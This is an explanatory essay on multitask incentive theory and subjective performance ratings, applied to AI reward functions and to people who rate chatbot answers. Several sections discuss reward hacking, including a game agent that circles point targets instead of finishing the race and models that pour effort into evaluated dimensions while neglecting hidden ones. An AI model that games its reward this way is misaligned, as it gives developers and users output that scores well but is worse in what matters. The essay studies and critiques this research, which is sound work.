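Suppose the measurement is exact and a unit of effort on either task is worth 1 to the school. If the tasks have nothing to do with each other, the best bonus is 1, because the teacher then earns exactly what her extra effort is worth. Now suppose that drilling tires her, so that for each extra unit of it she does half a unit less of the other teaching. The extra unit brings the school only 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the best bonus falls to 0.5. With exact measurement, the general rule is

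α = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂/C₂₂)

where B₁ and B₂ are the values of an extra unit of effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. C₁₂ is the rate at which effort on one task makes effort on the other more costly to the teacher, and C₂₂ is the rate at which the unmeasured task gets more costly as she does more of it. Their ratio is the amount of unmeasured effort she gives up for each extra unit of measured effort. An inexact measure lowers the bonus further, because the teacher dislikes risk and would want compensation for it. If the unmeasured task is valuable enough, α is negative, and the school should discourage drilling even though drilling is useful.

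The most extreme result concerns a homeowner who hires a contractor to remodel a house. She can easily check whether he finishes on time, but not how much attention he pays to detail. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the job is worthless without some of that attention. They also assume that he will willingly work some hours for a flat fee and doesn't mind how he divides them between speed and detail, so she can ask for a sensible division. Even the smallest bonus for finishing on time then gives him a reason to put every hour into speed. The flat fee is therefore best, even if she can measure the completion date perfectly and he doesn't mind risk.

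This could explain why such bonuses are rare in home remodelling but common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and monitor quality. Another explanation, which Holmstrom and Milgrom mention, is that homeowners often change the design halfway through, which makes any deadline meaningless. The argument for a flat fee also assumes that the contractor is completely indifferent between careful and careless work. One who took some pride in detail wouldn't abandon it for a tiny bonus. Even without that assumption, as long as the tasks compete for his time, the harder it is to measure one part of a job, the weaker the incentives should be on the other parts.

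Prendergast and Topel's remedy for favouritism is the opposite, to put extra weight on whatever nobody can corrupt. A firm may have both favouritism and unmeasured work, and then neither model alone is enough to decide what it should do.

The evidence Holmstrom and Milgrom cite is about the contracts firms choose. In the American electronic components industry, for example, the best predictor of whether a firm employed its own sales staff, instead of using independent agents on commission, was how hard it was to measure an individual's sales. This fits the model, but it doesn't show that anyone neglected unmeasured work. In his 1999 survey, Prendergast reports that empirical studies had found workers shifting their activities in response to incentive contracts. He also predicts that complex jobs, which offer many chances to do this, will typically have no explicit pay for performance.

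### When the measure diverges from value

In the teaching example, the test measures one valuable thing correctly and misses another. A measure can also go up without anything valuable happening. Baker (1992) shows in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* that contracts that pay a worker for something other than what the employer wants generally fail to produce the ideal effort, even from a worker who doesn't mind risk. He also shows that the efficiency of these contracts depends on how the measure is related to the employer's objective.

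Suppose a firm pays a writer for each citation in her answers to medical questions. Half the questions are disputed and half are settled. Each unit of effort adds one citation to an answer, but it adds a unit of value only if the question is disputed. Effort e costs her e²/2, so she adds citations until the next one costs her as much as it pays.

If the firm pays 1 per citation, she puts one unit of effort into every question. The average value and the average cost are both 0.5, so there is no net gain. The best rate is 0.5 per citation, which produces a net gain of 0.125 per question, half of what would be possible if she added citations only where they help. The count is exact, and more citations do improve the answers on average. The loss arises because the writer knows which questions need citations, but the firm pays her the same rate for every citation.

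### From contracts to reward functions

In reinforcement learning, developers train an AI system with a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to what the system does in each situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare the reward function to an employment contract. Contracts are nearly always incomplete because nobody can think of every contingency, drafting is expensive, and courts can't verify some of the things that matter. Developers have similar difficulties, but they are limited by what current methods can teach a system rather than by what courts can verify. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore consider it normal for a reward function to leave something out.

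OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle around targets that gave points and never finished the race. The multitask model also applies to self-driving cars. A developer can easily reward a car for arriving quickly, but not for making room for other drivers, so it may be better to reward speed less than the developer could.

Unlike an employee, an AI system has no wish to save itself effort, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that a conflict still arises as soon as the stated reward differs from what people value, because the system acts on the stated reward. A more important difference is that employees take account of things their contracts leave out. Someone hired to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase in her way, even though her contract doesn't mention vases, because she knows she might have to pay for it, lose the job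 or feel ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no such reason to avoid the vase. The multitask model likewise relies on the teacher with a fixed salary to teach some creative thinking, even though her contract doesn't pay her for it.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who gives a robot an objective that includes only some of the attributes of the world the person cares about. Resources are limited, so the robot has to trade attributes off against each other. If the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an included attribute, and score higher, so it would not have settled.

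Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer wants to maximize the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. Because users' attention is limited, the squares of the four attributes can't add up to more than 100. The system's objective includes only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Suppose, for illustration, that those two start at 1 each and the other two at 7 each, and that no attribute can go below zero. The total is 16. As the system shifts resources toward revenue and engagement, the total rises to its maximum of 20, when all four are at 5. If the shift continues until the other two reach zero, revenue and engagement are at about 7.1 each and the total falls to 14.1. The system's score, which counts only revenue and engagement, rises throughout, from 2 to 10 to 14.1, so anyone who watched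 only the score would see no reason to stop.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also identify when the losses have no limit. Roughly, gains on some attributes must never make up for unlimited losses on others, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The second condition matters for ratings of text. An answer about two medicines can't be less accurate than completely wrong, so the loss on a bounded scale of accuracy is also bounded, although the harm to a patient may be large.

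A reward function can also go wrong by slightly rewarding something that is useful only as a means. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which the only error is a reward for reaching an intermediate goal, set at a twentieth of the reward for the final one. After reaching the final goal, the system has to spend a very long time in an ordinary state, so pursuing that goal yields a low average reward. Staying at the intermediate goal yields a small but constant reward, which gives a higher average. Not every small error has such a large effect, since this one depends on the long wait. Rewarding citations for their own sake is the same kind of error, because their main use is to support an accurate answer.

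### The distortion index

In these AI models, the system optimizes only its stated objective. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) allows the system to also give some weight to what the developer really wants. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing what the score was meant to reward. In the paper's model, output quality has N dimensions, and the evaluation covers only K of them. The system divides a fixed budget of effort, B, among all N.

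Each dimension has a true weight, w, for how much the developer values it, and each covered dimension also has an evaluation weight, r. The alignment gap, λ, lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far the score drives the system's behaviour, as opposed to the developer's real aims. The system then behaves as if it gave the dimensions these effective weights:

- covered by the evaluation: λr + (1 − λ)w
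- not covered: (1 − λ)w

The distortion index, D, is the effective weight divided by the true weight. Every uncovered dimension has a D of 1 − λ, the lowest D in the model.

Suppose an answer has one visible dimension, presentation, and one hidden dimension, accuracy. The developer values them equally, so both true weights are 1. Quality on each is the square root of the effort spent on it, and there is one unit of effort to divide between them. The evaluation gives presentation a weight of 1, and the alignment gap is 0.5.

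The best division is half and half, with a total value of √0.5 + √0.5 = 1.414. But the system's effective weights are 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 for presentation and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for accuracy. It maximises

√(visible effort) + 0.5 × √(hidden effort)

With square roots, the best split of effort is proportional to the squares of the weights, here 1 to 0.25. Presentation therefore gets 0.8 of the effort and accuracy gets 0.2. The total value falls by about 5%, to √0.8 + √0.2 = 1.342, but accuracy falls by more, from 0.71 to 0.45.

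Wang and Huang propose that developers calculate the index before releasing a model, using the reward model to find r and experts or users to estimate w. Because the effort budget is fixed, whether a dimension gets too much effort depends on how its D compares with the D of the others. Wang and Huang instead state that a covered dimension gets too much effort only if its D is above 1, and too little if its D is below 1. In the example, however, presentation has a D of 1 and gets 0.8 of the effort instead of 0.5. If its evaluation weight were 0.5, its D would be 0.75, yet it would still get 0.69 of the effort. It gets too much in both cases because accuracy's D is only 0.5.

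Their claim that a higher D always means more effort also holds only if the dimensions have equal true weights. If accuracy were four times as valuable as presentation, it would have an effective weight of 2 and get more effort than presentation despite its lower D. A developer could still use the index to find neglected dimensions, but not by checking whether each value is above or below 1.

### How much of this is inevitable?

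Wang and Huang claim that *any* optimised AI system will neglect the dimensions its evaluation doesn't cover, whatever the training method, and that their axioms are ones no alignment researcher should deny. Within the model, the basic result is correct: uncovered dimensions get less than the ideal effort. How much less depends mainly on the alignment gap, as the same example shows:

| Alignment gap | Visible effort | Hidden effort | Total value | Loss |
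|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.414 | none |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1.412 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.342 | 5% |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.095 | 23% |

The theorem rules out a loss of exactly zero but doesn't establish whether the loss is trivial or serious. It also gives no reason to expect a gap of 0.9 rather than 0.1 in a real model. Wang and Huang suggest estimating the gap by comparing a model's behaviour with and without evaluation, but leave such experiments to future work.

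The axiom that evaluation is finite doesn't by itself imply that effort will be distorted. Under the axiom, an evaluation has fewer dimensions than quality does, and they argue that a single overall score is the worst case because it has only one. But if a grader's single score were exactly presentation plus accuracy, a system that maximised it would divide its effort equally between the two, without distortion. The distortion comes from a further assumption, built into the effective weights, that the score doesn't respond at all to some dimensions. This will often be true, but it depends on the particular raters and doesn't follow from evaluations being finite.

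Partial coverage is probably the more common case. The sound rater in the medicine example gave visible quality a weight of 1 and her noisy impression of accuracy a weight of 0.25. If she keeps scoring that way and the alignment gap is 0.5, accuracy has an effective weight of 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.625. The system then puts 0.72 of its effort into presentation and 0.28 into accuracy, for a total of 1.378. Her scores push the work toward what she can see even though she makes the best possible use of her evidence. So a drift toward visible features doesn't by itself show that the raters were biased.

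She could remove the distortion by giving her impression of accuracy the same weight as presentation, even though she knows that impression is mostly noise. Her average squared error would rise from 0.75 to 3, making her scores much worse estimates of each answer's quality. But the scores would give the system the right incentive to be accurate, and noise unrelated to the answers tends to average out over many scores. The best weights for judging finished work therefore differ from the best weights for influencing future work.

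The fixed budget also matters, because it means any extra effort on presentation has to come out of accuracy. With 11% more total effort, divided the same way, the system in the example would get back to a total value of 1.414, but its accuracy would still be only 0.47, well below the 0.71 of an ideal system with the original budget. If training on the score makes a model more capable overall, the developer may well be better off than with no evaluation at all. Wang and Huang's proof doesn't rule this out, because it shows a loss compared with the ideal, not with having no evaluation.

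They also argue that the problem gets worse as developers give models more tools, because each new tool can interact with all the others. If half of all pairs of tools add a dimension of quality, 10 tools create at least 32 dimensions and 100 tools create at least 2,575. An evaluation that covers two dimensions per tool would cover at most about 62% of the dimensions with 10 tools and under 8% with 100. This is a good reason to expect more gaps, but the calculation weights every dimension equally. If most of the new dimensions matter little, coverage can fall sharply without much loss of value.

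### When the same effort produces both

The model treats presentation and accuracy as separate products, each with its own supply of effort, but the two are often linked. A writer who lays out an argument step by step may find an error in the process. Wang and Huang accept that effort on visible quality can also improve hidden quality, but maintain that this weakens the distortion without removing it, as long as some hidden dimension is imperfectly correlated with all the visible ones.

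The claim that some distortion must remain is false in general once the dimensions share effort, as a small change to the example shows. If a fifth of the effort on presentation also counts as effort on accuracy, the ideal is to put 0.69 of the effort into presentation, for a total value of 1.5. The system puts everything into presentation and gets 1.447, so the loss shrinks from 5% to about 3.5%. If half the effort carries over, putting everything into presentation becomes the most effective way to improve the answer as a whole. The system already does this, so the loss is zero. The two dimensions are still imperfectly linked, since the system could have worked on accuracy alone.

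Holmstrom and Milgrom had already allowed for this. If drilling basic skills made the other teaching easier, so that each extra unit of drilling led the teacher to do half a unit more of the other teaching, their formula would give a bonus of 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, and the school should reward the measured task at more than its own value.

When hidden quality contributes to a visible feature, whether rewarding the feature protects that quality depends on how else a producer can create the feature. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan, 2026) is mainly about combining answers from several copies of a model, but its framework applies here too. A designer can reward only coarse features, and several dimensions of an output can contribute to the same feature. Suppose the feature is "looks thorough", and a unit of effort raises it by 0.6 if it goes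 into checking sources and by 1 if it goes into padding. A system that has a fixed amount of effort and responds only to this reward will pad. Making the reward bigger won't help, because padding still raises the feature more per unit of effort. If checking sources raised the feature by 1.1 instead, the same reward would make the system check.

A rater can't tell from old answers alone whether she is right to credit answers for looking thorough. Thorough-looking answers may have been more accurate before anyone rewarded that look, and she would have been right to credit it then. Once producers know she does, any who pad their answers will weaken the link between looking thorough and being accurate. Unless she revises the weight she gives to apparent thoroughness, it will become too high.

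### Writing captions for a person or an AI

One online experiment tested whether people change their work when they know that an AI system will judge it. The 208 participants each wrote captions of 150 to 400 characters for 20 images. The researchers told some participants that a person would score their captions and others that ChatGPT would. Both groups had the same criteria (interesting, effortful and accurate) and the same incentive, a $1 bonus for each caption in the top 30% for its image. ChatGPT and three graduate students then graded every caption, regardless of which grader its writer expected, giving up to 3 points for each criterion.

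People who expected ChatGPT to evaluate their captions wrote longer ones than people who expected a human evaluator. They also pasted in text for 20.1% of their captions, compared with 10.4% for the other group, which suggests that they used outside tools about twice as often. The researchers conclude that AI evaluation increases the quantity of output but lowers its quality after controlling for quantity.

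The raw grades are less clear. ChatGPT's grades averaged 6.32 out of 9 for captions written for a human and 6.05 for captions written for ChatGPT. The graduate students' grades averaged 4.97 and 5.07, the reverse order. This difference is small and comes from two of the three graders, but it is statistically significant. The students also graded pasted captions higher. When the researchers analysed pasted and unpasted captions separately, the students' grades no longer differed significantly by intended reader.

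Both sets of grades favour the captions written for a human only after controlling for length. An extra 100 characters raised the students' grades by about 1 point and ChatGPT's by about half a point. At that rate, the whole raw difference in the students' grades equals the effect of about ten extra characters. Captions written for ChatGPT got lower grades than captions of the same length written for a human, but they were longer on average, and in the students' grades the extra length more than made up for this.

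Whether it is right to control for length depends on why longer captions got higher grades. If the extra words were padding that impressed the graders, removing their effect gives a more accurate measure of quality. If they described more of the image, they made the captions better, and the control removes a real benefit of AI evaluation. The researchers say that longer captions often contain more detail and are probably more accurate as a result. Nobody checked the captions against an independent standard of accuracy, so the grades can't show whether the extra words were padding or useful detail.

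The experiment also doesn't isolate the multitask effect, because both groups worked to the same criteria and neither was told that length would count. The researchers suspect that people writing for a human expected her to prefer something short and polished. If so, these participants misjudged their readers, because the students rewarded length about twice as strongly as ChatGPT did. Motivation may also have differed. Participants with a human evaluator reported being happier about a high score than those with ChatGPT did (4.41 against 4.09 on a five-point scale), which could have led the first group to take more care with every part of the work.

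## What do experiments find when people rate other people's work?

Bol and Smith (2011), in *Spillover Effects in Subjective Performance Evaluation*, asked supervisors to judge how well a hypothetical employee handled office administration, and also showed them an objective measure of the employee's sales. A better sales figure led to higher marks for administration, even though the two were separate parts of the job.

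This could be sound inference, since a good salesperson may also be well organised. Bol and Smith therefore repeated the analysis without the participants who thought that one measure was informative about the other, and the sales figure still affected the marks. The remaining supervisors had, by their own account, no reason to consider sales, so the result looks like overweighting. But this interpretation relies on people's reports of their own reasoning, and a supervisor may use a link that she wouldn't mention if asked. The employee was also invented, so there is no true level of administrative skill to compare the marks with.

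Bol and Smith also varied whether something outside the employee's control had affected sales. Supervisors gave higher marks for administration when bad luck had lowered sales, but they did not give lower marks when good luck had raised them. A rater who used sales only as evidence would have corrected for both, because good luck makes the figure as misleading as bad luck does. Bol and Smith conclude that supervisors use their discretion over one task to make up for what seems unfair in the measurement of another. A mark for administration may therefore partly reflect the employee's luck in sales. This kind of compensation is different from inference and overweighting, and also from personal favouritism, since nobody had met the employee.

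### Records against a superior's judgement

Dai, Kuang and Tang (2018), in *Differential Weighting of Objective Versus Subjective Measures in Performance Evaluation*, tested whether raters prefer figures from records to equally reliable figures from a person. Their participants were 71 managers on a part-time executive course in China. Each played the human resources director of a medical wholesaler and scored two managers of distribution centres from 0 ("reassign") to 100 ("excellent").

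Both managers had beaten all their targets. One had beaten them by an average of 10.3% on two measures from company records (use of warehouse space and upkeep of equipment) and by 4.9% on two rated by a regional vice president (handling emergencies and developing staff). The other manager's results were the reverse. According to the instructions, the vice president's past ratings had been about as accurate and reliable as the records.

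If both kinds of measure deserve equal weight, the two managers should get about the same score. The manager who did better on the records averaged 82.5, and the other averaged 80.8. The 1.7-point gap was statistically significant (p = 0.012, one-sided) but small, and it varied a lot between participants (standard deviation 6.3).

Beating a target by the same percentage is not always equally impressive. Using 91% of a warehouse instead of 86% may be harder than getting a score of 88 from the vice president instead of 84. The second experiment partly deals with this problem by measuring innovation in two ways. Forty managers compared a candidate who was better at innovation with one who was better at using warehouse space. The warehouse figures always came from records. Nineteen managers were given innovation scores from the vice president, and the other 21 were given scores from project records.

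The candidate who was better at innovation scored 1.8 points lower than the other when the vice president judged innovation, but 1.9 points higher when it was measured from records. Dai and colleagues predicted this pattern, but the difference between the two groups was only marginally significant even in a one-sided test (p = 0.066). They also ran a version in which innovation was the same growth rate in both conditions and only its source differed. The gap between the candidates was significant when a superior had estimated the rate (p = 0.049) but not when it came from records (p = 0.122). One significant result and one non-significant result are weak evidence that the source changed the gap.

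Dai and colleagues attribute the preference to "lay scientism", the belief that information from non-human sources is more scientific than human judgement. They cite a study in which most people chose the more powerful of two stereos when a technical figure described its power, even though they said they would enjoy the other's richer sound more. In the first experiment, managers who called their own ratings scientific and objective tended to favour the records more, but this link was also only marginally significant. The managers were asked about their ratings after giving them, so they may have been justifying them.

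Two other groups of managers helped to test alternative explanations. One group of 34 rated all five measures about equally important, at 8.2 to 8.5 on an 11-point scale. The other group, of 40, thought human judgement was the better way to measure how well someone handles emergencies and develops staff, so the raters probably didn't mark those measures down out of a belief that they should have been objective.

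Dai and colleagues did not test whether participants believed the statement that the vice president was as reliable as the records. If they did, they overweighted the records, but they may instead have learned from years of reading generous appraisals to doubt any superior's scores. That doubt would be reasonable in many firms. Dai and colleagues cite archival research by Ittner, Larcker and Meyer (2003), who found that objective measures counted for more where the subjective ones were less accurate and reliable.

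Each participant scored both managers side by side, which made the contrast between records and opinions easy to notice. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that this contrast might matter less if raters saw one manager at a time. Comparison had another effect in an experiment they cite by Lipe and Salterio (2000), where superiors rating several subordinates relied too much on the measures that all of them shared and ignored those unique to each one.

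### Ratings outside the laboratory

Moers (2005), in *Discretion and bias in performance evaluation*, used company data on supervisors rating people they know. According to Dai and colleagues' summary, the paper found that using subjective measures makes ratings more lenient and more compressed. Neither tendency directly favours observable outputs.

Compression can still tilt a combined score toward the measured part. Suppose a firm averages a sales score and a supervisor's teamwork score with equal weights. Ann is 20 points ahead of Ben on sales, and the supervisor sees Ben as 40 points better at teamwork. If the supervisor reports only a quarter of that difference, Ann wins, because her 20-point lead on sales exceeds Ben's reported 10-point lead on teamwork. The effect is the same as giving sales a weight of 80% and the supervisor's actual impressions of teamwork a weight of 20%. Those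 weights are right if her impressions are as noisy as the rater's impressions of accuracy in the first section. But if she compresses her scores only because she dislikes telling people apart, the firm overweights sales, even though she doesn't favour sales and the formula weights both scores equally.

Other studies that Dai and colleagues summarise suggest that both causes operate. Bol (2011) found more compression and leniency where managers found it harder to gather information, which fits inference from poor evidence. Both were also greater where managers had stronger relationships with employees, which fits personal favouritism. In an experiment by Bol, Kramer and Maas (2016), more accurate information reduced compression only when others could see the results. Raters who cared only about accuracy would have used the better information whether or not others could see the results.

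The football ratings described earlier are the clearest case of marks that track a few conspicuous facts. Pappalardo and colleagues argue that the reporters use a "noticeability heuristic", picking out a few features of a player's game and checking whether any is far from normal. The marks cluster around 6 out of 10. Players with marks from 5.5 to 6.5 were close to average on every feature, while players with extreme marks had some extreme values. A model that only counted noticeable values among eight features correlated with the marks at 0.56, about as well as a model using all 150 technical features.

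This is weaker evidence for a heuristic than it seems. A reporter who carefully weighed every feature would also give average marks for average games and extreme marks for unusual ones. The eight features also include contextual facts, such as the team's goal difference, that the 150 technical features leave out, so the fairer comparison is with the model that had both kinds of information. Its correlation was 0.68, which suggests that the reporters' marks reflect something that a count of noticeable values misses.

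Gonzalo Higuaín's 10 is hard to explain as a judgement of a single game. The newspapers awarded that mark only twice in the dataset, and he received it when he scored three goals and broke the league's record for goals in a season. A version of the model that didn't include the record predicted an 8. The record depended mostly on earlier matches, so it should have added little to an estimate of how well he played that day. But newspapers may also use marks to celebrate achievements, and no one has defined what a 10 means.

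An employee's peers also affect the ratings they receive. *Peer Effects in Subjective Performance Evaluation* covers 75,413 ratings that 6,908 raters at a business school gave to 130 employees. Employees got lower ratings when their peers were better, including in settings where chance determined the peers, and the effect faded slowly over several months. Seeing a better colleague doesn't change the employee's own work, but it may teach the rater what good work looks like, so the lower rating could be better informed.

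### Supervisors with a correct answer to find

Kusterer and Sliwka's experiment, published in *Management Science* in 2025, is the best test here of whether raters give too much weight to what they see. Their typing task, described earlier, had correct answers, so they knew the true quality of the work. Nobody knew this in the other studies discussed so far.

Each worker typed ten pages of ten images, and the supervisor saw the results for one page or four. The time limit varied from 17 to 25 seconds a page, so one page was an unreliable guide to the rest. Supervisors had tried two pages themselves and had a chart of all 780 workers' performance, with the average (42.5%) and the standard deviation (15.5) printed beside it.

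Kusterer and Sliwka randomly divided the worker–supervisor pairs into six groups of 130. In some groups the worker earned an extra 2 cents for every point in the rating. In some, the supervisor lost money for errors, at a rate of $0.0004 times the squared error. The results were as follows, with squared errors calculated from their regression and rounded:

| Worker's pay depends on rating | Supervisor paid for accuracy | Pages seen | Average rating | Average squared error | Variation in performance that ratings predict |
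|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 1 | 43.2 | 540 | 18% |
| No | Yes | 1 | 42.6 | 440 | 12% |
| Yes | No | 1 | 51.5 | 730 | 8% |
| Yes | Yes | 1 | 46.7 | 540 | 13% |
| Yes | No | 4 | 50.4 | 560 | 17% |
| Yes | Yes | 4 | 45.5 | 360 | 26% |

With no money at stake, the supervisors were not lenient, and their average rating of 43.2 was almost the same as the workers' true average. When the rating determined a bonus, the average rose by 8.3 points. The supervisors never met the workers and would not deal with them again, so this increase reflects a general willingness to give a stranger about 17 cents at no cost to oneself, rather than personal favouritism. Kusterer and Sliwka note that it agrees with an earlier meta-analysis, in which ratings given for pay rises or promotions were more lenient than those given for research or feedback.

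Paying supervisors for accuracy eliminated about two-thirds of the leniency that the bonus had caused, although this estimate is imprecise (significant only at the 10% level). The incentive was small, since a supervisor paid for accuracy would lose less than 3 cents on average by adding 8.3 points to her best estimate. Without a bonus, there was no leniency to remove, so accuracy pay had no significant effect on the average rating.

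In the first group, a page result 10 points higher raised the supervisor's rating by about 6 points. Kusterer and Sliwka find that the average ratings in this group were close to those a perfectly rational supervisor would give. A bonus raised ratings overall but did not significantly change the effect of the page result. In the groups with a bonus, the effect of a 10-point difference rose from about 5 points when supervisors saw one page to about 7 when they saw four. A rational supervisor would also give the result more weight when it covered more pages.

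This is strong evidence against the idea that people generally overweight whatever they can see. On average, the supervisors did not treat the visible page as if it were the whole job. Showing more of the work did not raise ratings either, as it should have if people gave credit for visibility alone. Average ratings were about 1 point lower with four pages than with one, and the difference was not significant.

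The individual ratings were much less accurate than the averages suggest. A supervisor who ignored the evidence and gave every worker the printed average of 42.5 would have had an average squared error of about 242, the variance of the workers' true performance. The supervisors' actual error was larger in all six groups, and more than twice as large in the first, even though they had useful evidence.

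Most of this error is scatter. Supervisors who saw the same result often gave different ratings, whereas sound raters with the same information would agree. In the two groups without a bonus, the page result accounted for only about a third of the variation in ratings. An average slope near the ideal also doesn't show that any one supervisor had the right slope. If six supervisors in ten gave the page result too much weight by copying it and the other four ignored it, the average slope would still be 0.6.

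The scatter also affects how to read the spread of ratings. Best estimates from noisy evidence vary less than true performance and should spread out as the evidence improves. But in the first group, the ratings had a variance of 638, compared with 243 for performance. When supervisors had four pages instead of one, the variance of their ratings fell from 633 to 562 without accuracy pay and from 551 to 445 with it. Kusterer and Sliwka (2022) discuss an earlier draft of the study in *Social Preferences and Rating Biases in Subjective Performance Evaluations*. They explain that supervisors responded more to performance but also made fewer mistakes in using the evidence, and the second effect was larger. They suggest that people may think harder when the evidence is worth the effort. A firm that measured centrality only by how tightly ratings cluster would have concluded that the supervisors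 with better information were less willing to distinguish between workers.

Bonuses made the ratings both too high and less informative, as would be expected if some supervisors exaggerated more than others in unpredictable ways. With one page and no pay for accuracy, the ratings predicted 18% of the variation in true performance when no bonus was at stake and 8% when one was.

Kusterer and Sliwka had expected the most generous supervisors to be the worst raters. To measure generosity, they had supervisors divide money between themselves and a worker they were not rating. When a bonus was at stake, generous supervisors were not significantly more lenient than the others, and their ratings had smaller errors across all the groups. In the 2022 draft, supervisors classed as prosocial spent 110 seconds on the rating, while those classed as individualistic spent 86. Generosity was not randomly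 assigned, so a related trait, such as conscientiousness, may explain the difference. Still, carelessness seems to have caused more rating error in this experiment than generosity did.

The experiment made accurate inference relatively easy. The visible and hidden pages contained the same kind of work, the instructions defined performance exactly, and the screen showed the figure that supervisors most needed to combine with the page. By contrast, the students who judged Tom W. had to recall how common each field of study was, and relied on the sketch instead. The typing task also had no layout or confident tone that could distract a supervisor. Kusterer and Sliwka describe the degree of subjectivity as relatively low. Bol and Smith found signs of overweighting when raters had to combine different kinds of evidence without a common unit, as did Dai and colleagues. Overweighting may therefore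 depend on that difficulty, but the studies differ in too many other ways to establish this.

Some raters will also pay to learn about effort they cannot see. In the experiment in *Subjective performance evaluation and social preferences* (2008), superiors managed a team and could spend their own money to learn how much effort each member had made. Some did, although purely selfish superiors would not have, and the paper attributes this to concerns for fairness and for repaying trust. So a rater's reliance on visible results may depend partly on how much it costs her to look further.

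### Favourites and the people who court them

Experiments that vary a rater's relationship to the person she rates provide clear evidence of personal favouritism. Brandts and coauthors found that managers were biased in favour of employees they had hired and against those they had explicitly decided not to hire. In three of their treatments, employees whom others had assigned to the group shared the manager's bias. A manager who wants to justify a past decision has a reason, unrelated to visible output, to favour the person she hired.

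Evidence from real workplaces is harder to classify. Kusterer and Sliwka cite a study by Breuer, Nieken and Sliwka (2013) in which supervisors gave better ratings to people they had worked with for longer, even when objective performance was the same. The supervisors may have liked these workers more. But they had also had more time to see good work that the objective measure missed, so the better ratings could have been a sound inference.

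*Subjective evaluation and bureaucratic performance* (de Janvry, He and colleagues, 2023) reports a field experiment with state employees in China. It tested whether employees lobby supervisors who have discretion over evaluations, as economists expect. Lobbying includes flattery and personal favours, but also extra effort on tasks the evaluator sees more easily or cares more about. Making employees uncertain about who would evaluate them discouraged attempts to influence a particular evaluator and significantly improved their performance.

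The result shows that workers try to win over an evaluator they can identify, and that the employer loses useful work when they do. It doesn't show that the evaluators rewarded this behaviour. It also doesn't separate favours, which would exploit personal favouritism, from a shift of effort toward visible tasks, which would exploit a rater's limited view. Uncertainty about who the evaluator will be should reduce favours more than it reduces the shift toward visible tasks, because employees need to know who will judge them to flatter that person, but not to polish work that any evaluator would notice.

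None of these experiments randomly chose which part of a job the rater could see and which part was hidden. Kusterer and Sliwka came closest by randomly varying which pages a supervisor saw and how many, but every page contained the same task. In Bol and Smith's experiment, the objective figure was always sales, and Dai and colleagues varied the source of the innovation score but showed it clearly to everyone. A direct test would give each worker two different tasks, randomly choose which one the supervisor could observe well, and compare the supervisor's ratings with known results on both. If the supervisor gave the better observed task more weight than the quality of the evidence justified, whichever task it was, its visibility would be the cause.

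## Do people rating AI answers reward what they can see?

People who rate chatbot answers have a harder job than the supervisors in Kusterer and Sliwka's typing experiment, because each answer mixes clarity, tone, coverage and accuracy, and nobody tells the raters how often similar answers are wrong. Studies find that people favour longer, more confident and more heavily cited answers. It is harder to show that they favour them too much, because the answers usually differed in content as well.

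### How people produce preference labels

For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo paid native English speakers, recruited through the online study marketplace Prolific, to score two answers to the same prompt. The annotators imagined that they had sent the prompt themselves and scored each answer from 1 to 5 by "whatever criteria you think are important". They earned £0.30 per pair, and median pay was more than £13 an hour, so a typical annotator spent less than about 83 seconds reading the prompt and both answers and scoring them. A separate group earned £0.60 per pair for checking the answers for specific errors. At the same hourly rate, they had less than three minutes to check two answers for at least seven kinds of error, and they were instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google.

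Other ratings come from the people who asked the question. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, a visitor types a question, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the one she prefers. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected 12,652 votes in seven weeks on a version of the site for models that search the web. These voters know what they wanted from an answer, which a paid annotator has to guess. But people often ask a question because they don't know the answer, so it's hard for them to tell whether the reply is right.

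Researchers commonly summarise such votes with the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each answer a score and assumes that the first answer wins with probability

1/(1 + e^(−d))

where d is its lead in score over the second. A lead of 0 gives it an even chance, and a lead of 2 gives it an 88% chance. Researchers can also add features such as length to the model. The coefficient on a feature then estimates how much a lead in that feature adds to d.

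### What raters manage to check

The annotators who looked for errors agreed closely on whether a model had refused to answer, which anyone can see (0.94 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed less on whether an answer contained factual errors, which take research to find (0.64).

Hosking and colleagues also slipped in answers that the same model had written for a different prompt. Annotators rated these lower more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were paying attention. But they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in these answers, although neither depends on the prompt. The instructions had told them to judge each kind of error separately, and said that a correct but irrelevant answer should still pass on factuality. Their judgments of relevance, which is easy to see, affected their judgments of accuracy, which is harder to see. The suspicion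 of extra errors was unfounded, although an annotator who looked nothing up might reasonably suspect an off-topic answer of other faults.

When Hosking and colleagues used the reported errors to predict the first group's overall scores, refusals had the largest weight. Factual errors and misstatements of the prompt had much less weight. The first group may not have cared much about accuracy, or may have cared but not noticed the errors. The second group also missed many errors, so its reports would predict the scores poorly even if the first group did care about accuracy.

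The rating form changed how much errors counted in the overall scores. Annotators who had just checked the answers for errors gave overall scores that followed those errors more closely than other annotators' scores did. Similarly, students' happiness ratings in Kahneman's survey followed their answers about dates more closely when the question about dates came first.

### Length

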